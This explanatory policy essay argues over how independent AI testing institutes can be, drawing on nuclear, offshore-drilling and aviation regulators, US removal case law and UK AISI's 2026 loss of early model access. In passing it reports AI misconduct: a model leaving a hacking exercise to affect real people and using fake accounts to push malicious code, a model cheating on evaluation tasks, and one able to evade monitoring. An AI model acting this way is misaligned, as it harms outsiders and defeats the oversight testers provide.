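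The authority acted very differently. It wrote stricter rules in 2013 and applied them to existing plants, and no Japanese reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015. In 2024 it issued its first outright refusal, barring a reactor at Tsuruga from restarting because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath.

The government still found ways to influence Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. In 2014 ministers replaced Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose strictness had annoyed the utilities, when his term ended. One of the new commissioners had received money from the nuclear industry. In 2023 the authority accepted a plan to let reactors run beyond 60 years and to move the limit on their operating lives into a law that the economy ministry administers. The vote was four to one, and the dissenter objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

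The weakest of the three separations was the breakup of the US Minerals Management Service. This part of the Interior Department leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that staff in the service's Denver royalty office had taken gifts from oil company employees and had sex and used drugs with some of them. In May 2010, a month after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, the Interior Secretary ordered the service split into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

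All three stayed in the Interior Department, and the leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission on the spill asked Congress to create a separate safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, but Congress didn't do so. The department wrote tougher drilling rules and hired more inspectors. Yet in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the safety bureau was still relying on investigation and enforcement procedures from before the spill.

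It is hard to say how much of this was due to separation. In Japan and the Gulf of Mexico, separation followed a disaster, and disasters make almost any regulator stricter for a while. The American nuclear split is better evidence because no accident caused it. Conduct there did change, but slowly, and most clearly where the new body had its own research money. An AI institute that leaves a promotional ministry but still needs that ministry's approval for its test plan would resemble the Gulf bureaus more than the NRC.

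The nuclear cases also make the Department of Energy an odd place to shelter CAISI. The department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role, and Transformer reports that it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

### What a tester could lose by leaving

UK AISI's supporters can reply that it has influence because it is close to ministers. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2025 the institute took an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer credits it with more influence across government than CAISI has. An arm's-length body might wait weeks for a meeting that Leung could get the same day. It might also lose access to secret information that some of its tests need, such as what intelligence agencies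 know about weapons programmes.

A testing body can handle secrets without being part of a ministry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is outside every department, yet its staff have security clearances and inspect the plants that make fuel for the navy's reactors. Access to secrets depends on who holds a clearance and what the sharing agreements allow, and a statute can set both.

A testing body's influence is harder to secure. CAISI's experience shows that being inside a department doesn't guarantee it, because Commerce blocked Mythos and Fable while paying little attention to its own testers. The seat in White House meetings that H.R. 9363 offers wouldn't guarantee it either, since officials can listen to the testers and then make the decision without them.

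Delay is a serious drawback of separation. Japan took 18 months to open its new nuclear authority after Fukushima, even with the urgency the disaster created. Developers release frontier models every few months, so an institute that spent a year negotiating pensions, buildings and a new founding law could miss several releases and lose staff to developers.

Some economists would argue that someone has to weigh a technology's benefits against its risks, and that a body responsible only for safety will be too cautious. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have said this for decades. The objection is weaker against an institute that only tests and reports, because ministers still weigh the benefits and risks. It would be stronger if the institute could block releases.

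One compromise is to keep the testing body close to the centre of government but outside the ministry that seeks investment. Britain has done roughly this by moving UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. The current prime minister has asked developers to be transparent, but a successor who cared more about attracting their data centres would be just as close to the institute and could move it again without a vote.

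### How far the law protects the head of an institute

For 90 years, American commissions had stronger protection. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress require a cause, such as neglect of duty, before the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The NRC's commissioners had the same protection.

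President Trump began removing it in 2025. In February he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant draft rules to the White House and to follow his and the attorney general's reading of the law. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months, and criticised it for being too cautious about remote risks. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not needlessly limit nuclear power. Three weeks after the May order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause.

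Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025. Her termination letter did not accuse her of misconduct but stated that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of dozens of similar commissions can now probably be dismissed at will too.

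On the same day, however, the Court upheld the protection of the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI safety institute that is a few years old has no such tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

The ruling makes it harder to give an American institute enforcement powers while protecting its head from dismissal by the president. The majority said an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", for example by writing binding rules or suing in federal court. An institute that could demand a model and punish refusal would probably meet that description, so the president could dismiss its head. An institute that tested only by agreement would have a better argument for protection, but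 it would depend on developers for access. That argument might still fail, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power and said that anything left of *Humphrey's Executor* was gone.

The law is also unsettled on whether the president can directly remove a junior officer appointed by a department head, which a CAISI director might be. Older rulings let Congress restrict the dismissal of some of these officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on them.

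Congress can still make an agency harder for a president to control. It can require Senate consent for appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority large enough to need at least one vote from the other party. These rules would slow a president who wanted a commission to drop a line of testing, but they would also slow the commission itself, and the Senate could stop it working altogether by refusing to confirm members.

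Another option is to put the testers under Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. A similar testing office could examine AI models by agreement with developers and report to legislators without a president's permission, though under a 1986 ruling it could not enforce the law against a developer. Its weak point would be its reliance on Congress, which stopped funding its own technology office in 1995.

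The American case law does not bind Britain, where an Act of Parliament can protect the head of a statutory body from dismissal. But ministers may still be able to pressure the head into resigning. In January 2025 they wanted the Competition and Markets Authority, an independent statutory regulator, to do more for economic growth. Its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from them, and they appointed Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

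## What voluntary access buys and what it costs in independence

An AI safety institute needs models to test, even if no minister can dismiss its head. Supporters of voluntary arrangements think they give testers more access than a law would. Critics think an institute that can lose access to models will be careful not to offend the companies that supply them.

### What cooperation gets

The first benefit of voluntary access is that a developer that trusts an institute can share a model before release, when faults are easier to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

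Testers can also get versions of a model that the public never sees. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026.

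Developers can also offer their engineers' help. The non-profit tester METR has no legal power to demand anything, but when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI gave it the final model, a copy without the usual guardrails, and access to the raw reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for outside testers and answered a questionnaire about risks.

Supporters also argue that developers are more candid when they cooperate voluntarily. A legal demand covers only what somebody thought to ask for, whereas an engineer on good terms with the testers may mention, unprompted, that the model behaves oddly on long tasks. If a wrong answer could bring a fine, company lawyers will probably read every answer first. The argument is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders don't see what developers tell testers under either arrangement. Some supporters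 add that a law compelling access could lead developers to keep their models out of the country.

Voluntary access limits an evaluator's independence even when cooperation goes well. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. OpenAI let METR publish an embarrassing result, that it had caught Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tried with the same setup. But readers can't know whether OpenAI objected to anything else.

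Voluntary access can also be shallow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI's finding that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. UK AISI therefore made no claim on the question most important to a buyer, whether Astra actually gets past monitors.

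### What the fear of losing access could do

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much an institute might give up to keep its access. Suppose access is worth *v* a year to the institute. The institute cares somewhat less about each later year, so it multiplies the value by a discount factor *d*, a number below 1, for every year it has to wait. All the access it could lose from next year onwards is then worth:

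dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

Now suppose a critical report adds a probability *p* that the developer will cut the institute off for good. The institute publishes only if the report's value is greater than:

p × dv/(1 − d)

With *v* at 10 and *d* at 0.9, future access is worth 90. If *p* is 0.2, the institute holds back any report worth less than 18, which is nearly the value of two years of access. If *p* is 0.02, the threshold is only 1.8. The units are arbitrary and nobody has measured *p*, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how cautious a real institute is. But they show that a small risk of permanent exclusion can outweigh a fairly valuable report.

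The threshold also depends on how long the exclusion lasts. If the developer would shut the institute out for one year and then restore access, a *p* of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.2 × 9, or 1.8.

The calculation understates the problem in one respect, because a real institute can also publish a milder report. Suppose the full report is worth 25 and a milder version is worth 15, but the milder wording reduces *p* from 0.2 to 0.02. The full report is above the threshold of 18 and leaves the institute 7 better off. The milder version leaves it 13.2 better off, so the institute publishes that one, and the public never learns that a fuller version was possible.

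In other respects the calculation is too pessimistic. It leaves out the developer's need for a credible tester. A company that cut off UK AISI a week after a bad report would look as if it had something to hide, and would give ministers an argument for compulsory testing. That should keep *p* low as long as the company cares about its customers' trust and the British government's opinion. The calculation also treats *v* as fixed, although access is worth much less to the public if the institute never publishes anything unwelcome.

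UK AISI's dealings with Anthropic are some evidence that *p* is small, or that the institute is braver than assumed in the calculation. In October 2026, 11 weeks after the institute's critical report, the two published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. An institute desperate to please Anthropic would probably have kept that disagreement private. The original incident is a weaker test of the institute's courage, because the model had affected outsiders who could have gone public themselves.

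### How UK AISI lost access in September 2026

Between those two publications, UK AISI lost early access to some American models. By then the US government already had a say in who could use them. In June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 Washington-approved partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

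On 1 September Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5.1 had stronger safeguards and was available to anyone. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations, all of them American at first. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The American organisation METR did test the new model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Cabinet Office responded only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

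OpenAI released Astra with UK AISI's results in the system card, two days after another company released Mythos 5.1 without involving the institute.

Both companies released more models on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked them not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the case of Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it.

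A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but neither company would discuss it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treated the September launches as a second refusal by Anthropic, but neither company answered his questions.

| Model | Developer | Release | Did UK AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
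| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes, in limited time |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Press reports suggest not; Anthropic has not confirmed it |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Press reports suggest not; OpenAI has not confirmed it |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for this behind the scenes. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could see again, although earlier reports of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

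Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the usual figure of 17 days for the loss of access, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual loss may have been longer. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute since 1 September, 40 days before the reversal, and the press reports don't give the date of the original request. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic's decision. That may be right, since Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, but the company has not said who first proposed leaving Britain out.

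The case shows that a developer's goodwill isn't enough to secure access when its own government objects. The White House apparently only had to ask, and both companies had good reason to take the request seriously because they had seen the Commerce Department block Mythos and Fable that summer.

It is much weaker evidence about whether developers punish criticism. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after UK AISI's damaging report on Mythos 5, which looks much like retaliation from outside. But the American government's wishes explain the decision at least as well, and a company seeking revenge probably would not have published alongside the institute in October. OpenAI shared Astra and published an unwelcome finding, but it did so before the request became public, so its conduct doesn't settle the question either. A better test would be a case where a developer withdrew access after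 a bad report without any government asking it to.

This kind of political risk could make an institute more willing to criticize developers, because it would have less future access to lose. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that Washington ends access for good, whatever the institute publishes. Future access is then worth about 26 instead of 90, and with *p* at 0.2 the threshold for a critical report falls from 18 to about 5. But the institute would also have more reason to avoid offending Washington, so it would not become more independent.

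### Cooperation with a sanction behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known case for cooperation between regulators and companies. They described a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades. If a company won't listen, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then perhaps prosecution, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

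In this theory, persuasion works because both sides know that tougher measures will follow if it fails. A regulator that punishes everyone breeds resentment and makes honest companies defensive, but one that can only persuade is easy to ignore. Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai later found some support for the first point in Australian nursing homes. Homes whose managers felt that inspectors trusted them tended to comply better afterwards. Those inspectors worked for a government that could cut off a home's funding, so we can't infer from this finding how trust works when the inspector has no power.

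UK AISI has only the sanctions at the base of the enforcement pyramid. It can criticise developers publicly or ask ministers for a new law. These are real sanctions, but they are slow, and the second depends on Parliament. The EU AI Office has had the stronger sanctions at the upper levels, including fines, since August 2026, which is too recent to show whether developers are more candid with a body that can fine them.

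Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that cooperation could encourage capture. When the same officials and company staff deal with each other repeatedly, they learn to trust each other, but it also becomes easier for them to trade favours. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a consumer group, access to the same information as the regulator and the power to act against the company if the regulator would not. For an AI institute, the nearest equivalent would be an outside group that sees the test results under the same secrecy rules and can complain to Parliament.

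The American nuclear industry tested a version of this cooperation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams, which include engineers from other utilities, watch operators at work and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but has traditionally revealed them to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

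Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the secrecy helped. Staff could admit mistakes to visiting engineers without the press finding out, and a chief executive with a bad rating had to face colleagues who knew that one more accident could ruin them all. The plants did improve. A typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was also writing tougher rules in those years.

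The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO's peer pressure relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had done too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

Secrecy also kept the public from judging INPO's work. When a consumer group sued to see incident reports that INPO had given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily, and the court wanted it to keep doing so. The group had warned that companies could hide information by volunteering what the agency might otherwise have demanded. The same risk exists when an AI developer offers an institute its incident records on condition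 that nobody else sees them.

INPO's success may not carry over to AI. American utilities mostly had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost little by showing another utility's engineer around their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. An accident caused by one company's model might hurt them all, as Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry, but they have less reason to trust each other than the utilities did.

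### When the regulator relies on the company's own checks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the formal power that UK AISI lacks. No new type of airliner could carry passengers in the United States without its certificate. It still missed a fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, partly because it had handed much of the checking to Boeing.

American law has long let the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. The practice has a sensible basis, since the FAA could never hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of such employees, whom it chose and managed itself. The unit eventually had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. The FAA delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans at first and nearly nine in ten by late 2016.

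One new feature was software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor. Some key FAA officials didn't know about the change. In 2016 they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would operate only in rare conditions. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

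Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Delegation made the deception easier, but it also put pressure on honest employees. In Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

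The 737 MAX crashes suggest that legal power alone would not make an AI institute independent. The FAA could have demanded almost any document about MCAS, but its officials didn't know which one to demand. An AI institute is in a similar position whenever it runs out of time and accepts the developer's own results. UK AISI did better with Astra because it said which tests it had not completed, but readers still have to rely mainly on OpenAI's figures for how Astra behaves on long tasks.

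The comparison has limits. Boeing's employees approved the design on the government's behalf, which no AI developer does for UK AISI. Aircraft makers also work to detailed safety rules, so a checker can tell whether a part complies. Testers of AI models often first have to work out what to measure, and may need the developer's help more than the FAA needed Boeing's.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA now individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system. A testing institute could adopt a similar rule without any new law. It would run its own tests for any dangerous ability that is new in a model, and accept a developer's results only for kinds of test where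 it has repeated a sample and got the same results.

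## A legal right to test models

A testing institute with a legal right to see models could publish a harsh report without worrying that the developer would shut it out next time. In the earlier calculation, an institute with access worth 10 a year and a 20% risk of permanent exclusion would hold back any report worth less than 18. Suppose a law guaranteed four-fifths of that access, while the rest, such as help from the developer's engineers, still depended on goodwill. Only access worth 2 a year would then be at risk, and the threshold would fall to 3.6. A loosely written law might guarantee far less than four-fifths.

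### What an access law has to settle

Legislators have to decide which developers to cover. Many drafts set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before it finishes the model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below a fixed threshold.

The law must also specify when the right applies. Testing every model before release gives the earliest warning but takes the most staff. If the right begins only once a model is on sale, the institute can't find faults before the public is exposed to them. An institute that must first show grounds for suspicion may be unable to test at all, since the evidence is often in the records it wants to see.

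Testers hardly need a law to use the public interface, which is open to any customer, but they do need one to get a copy of the model with the safeguards off. They also need to see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, summaries of that reasoning were often missing. An institute that had the weights could test without the developer watching, though it would also become a target for thieves. Internal records can reveal things that testing may never find, such as a fault that engineers noticed and then trained the model to hide.

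A fine imposed after two years of litigation won't give testers access to a model in time. A company expecting to earn $50 million a day from a new model might also pay $1 million a day to keep testers away from it. Barring the release until testers have had access is a much stronger penalty. But a slow institute could then delay the release, so the law needs a deadline after which the developer can release the model even if testing is unfinished.

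Supporters of voluntary access worry that legal demands bring in cautious lawyers. American banking law partly addresses this problem. Since 2006, banks have been able to give their supervisors legally privileged documents, such as advice from their lawyers, without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. An AI law could include the same protection, which would remove one reason for developers to refuse to share documents.

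Finally, either the institute or the developer has to go to court if they disagree. If the institute needs a judge's order before it can test, the developer can gain months by contesting each request. The developer gains much less from a dispute if the institute can demand access at once and the developer has to sue to stop it.

### The European, American and British texts

The EU has the most developed access right. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets the EU AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and Article 101 sets the fines.

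Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a more extensive right in September 2025, in their bill to put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The British government tabled its own clause on 19 October 2026, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

| Part of the right | EU AI Act | 2025 Senate bill | British clause |
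|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Those whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Possibly suppliers to essential services |
| Trigger | Documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or the office is investigating a large-scale risk | Every covered model, before release | Probably a matter for later regulations |
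| Depth | Programming interface, source code and other "appropriate technical means" | Code, training data and weights, on request | Inspection and testing, on a critic's reading |
| Deadline | The Commission sets one in each request | No release until the developer complies | Probably a matter for later regulations |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least $1 million a day | Sanctions |

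The EU's powers are extensive, but the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the AI Office has no clear right to examine a model that a developer is about to release. A voluntary code partly fills this gap, because developers that sign it agree to send the office a report on a model's risks by about the time they release it. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties.

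The office can test a model without first asking for documents when it is investigating what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning serious harm on a large scale from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office an alert. The office may still decide to do nothing, but officials who had grown too close to a developer would then have to ignore a written warning from people outside the Commission.

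The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or for giving incomplete or misleading answers, even if the developer was only careless. That addresses part of what went wrong between Boeing and the FAA. A developer can challenge a demand in the EU courts, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the demand. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not these powers. The powers have been enforceable for only four months, so they may not yet have been tested by a developer refusing a demand for something valuable.

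In the United States, CAISI would still need developers' agreement under H.R. 9363, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors. In October 2026, Politico published a different draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

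Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before blocking a model, whereas in the EU the Commission can restrict a model first and the developer then has to sue. The draft rule would protect developers from a panicky or vindictive administration, which Anthropic had reason to fear because the Commerce Department had blocked its models that year. But testers would rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, particularly if they had seen little of the model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. By drafting the rules for its own examination, Anthropic was also engaging in the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often.

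### What the British clause gives UK AISI

The clause had a narrow official purpose. Telecompaper reported that it would help the government learn how cybersecurity incidents involving AI occur and prevent a recurrence, and that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. A week earlier, Narayan (2026) had told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how to use the bill against "loss of control" as well as cyberattacks, for instance by having organisations report near misses.

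Smith (2026), a critic, reads the clause much more broadly, arguing in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models. Smith also complains that the government tabled it at the last stage for substantial amendments, with perhaps one day of debate, on 26 October. That complaint is fair if the power is as wide as Smith claims.

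The bill amends regulations that cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers. A minister told the Lords in July 2026 that the regulations' scope was "precise". Smith thinks the bill could still cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. That seems plausible if the developer has a contract to supply the energy company. It seems less plausible if the company only downloaded the model's weights, because the bill as introduced in November 2025 let regulators designate only businesses that supply an operator directly.

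Even on the broad reading, the clause probably gives UK AISI no right of its own. The existing regulations assign enforcement to sector regulators, such as Ofgem for energy, and UK AISI isn't one of them. A regulator might ask the institute to run a test, but the regulator would choose which model to test and when. Four weeks after the government tabled the clause, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described UK AISI as having no legal power to compel companies to share models.

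The following day the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British law, and made recommendations on all ten. The other gaps include the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of controls on models that developers use internally before release. The committee wants ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and scientists to inform them. That division suits an institute that tests and advises. Developers would also have less reason to fight over access if the testers could not block their products.

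An earlier plan to put the institute into law would still have left it dependent on developers for access to models, because legal status does not by itself include a right to test them. A government response to a different Commons committee had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it described the institute's statutory footing as a way to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

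Some British critics think access would not be enough. In June 2026 a peer told the Lords that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* makes the same objection in general terms.

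A legal right to test models would not have changed the outcome for Fable 5 and Mythos, since UK AISI had already tested them. It would have helped with Mythos 5.1, which the institute did not see before release. A power to block releases would require stronger protection from capture, because more would be at stake.

Others would shift the burden of proof to developers. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It proposed that developers of advanced models should also need approval before release, and that evaluators should have access to the models and the parts around them. A drug company that withholds its trial data doesn't get approval, so the regulator seldom has to fight for access. This approach would be harder to apply to AI because testers have nothing like the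 decades of agreed trial methods that drug regulators rely on.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives another reason for the law to cover developers directly. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. A regulator that inspects a hospital can see how staff use a chatbot but can't learn from the hospital how the developer trained the model.

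### The risk of losing the models

The most serious objection is that a country that demands access to foreign models may not get them at all. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this case on the BBC on 6 December 2026. He said that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law to make them go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He argued that a legal step that cost Britain its access to frontier models "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He pointed out that the best models appear first in the United States and some time later in China. He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

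Losing access would do serious harm. According to Narayan, two British government pilot programmes used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Attackers abroad would keep using the newest models while British defenders waited for them. The institute could also suffer, because a developer that resented a new law might stop offering anything beyond what the law required. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as their models become more powerful.

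The law could also be hard to enforce, because most leading developers have their headquarters outside Britain. If one ignored a fine, the government's last resort would be to bar its model, which would deprive British users of it. A developer that knew ministers would never do this might not take the law very seriously.

The American government could object as well. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Britain might keep an access law despite a developer's objections but drop it because of a trade dispute.

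The statistics cited for the objection are weaker than the argument. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, and blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law that specifically regulated frontier models, so a legal right to test can't explain the 7%. Data protection law or commercial choices about which market to serve first might explain some of it.

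The EU figure is four percentage points higher, which roughly indicates how much heavier regulation might add. But that gap could reflect European rules on privacy and competition more than the AI Act. When Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some of its models from the EU, its main complaint was about restrictions on using Europeans' data for training. The percentages also count a model that arrived a week late the same as one that never arrived, and that difference is what matters most in defending British hospitals and power stations.

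Without a law, British access is also less secure than Reynolds's argument implies. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed to American restrictions on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. That autumn, UK AISI lost early access for 17 days. Ministers recovered it by negotiation, in part at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, and by 12 October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A law might not have prevented the loss, because a developer forced to choose between a British statute and the American government's wishes would probably have obeyed the American government and delayed the British release.

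Companies sometimes stay in a country when a regulator makes demands. Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require platforms to show how their algorithms work. Some small sites have blocked British users rather than comply with the Act, but Facebook and YouTube have stayed.

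Britain could also reduce the extra work for developers by requiring the same access, in the same form, as Article 92, which any developer that sells in the EU already has to be ready for. Leaving Britain would then save a developer very little work. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, also has its headquarters in London, where British inspectors could visit it, although its parent company is American.

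Reynolds's objection is strongest against a rule that no model may launch in Britain until testers have finished with it, and much weaker against a right to test models already on sale there within short deadlines. But testing only after launch gives up the early warning that makes pre-deployment testing valuable. A compromise would be to require access, say, three weeks before a British launch and let the launch go ahead on time whatever the testers had found. The delay would then be known in advance, and would be at most three weeks for a model first released in the United States.

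### What inspectors did with full access

Inspectors in other industries have had the deepest kind of access for decades. US national bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them can go to prison for up to five years. Nuclear plants must give NRC inspectors a free office on site and let them move around as quickly as employees do. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

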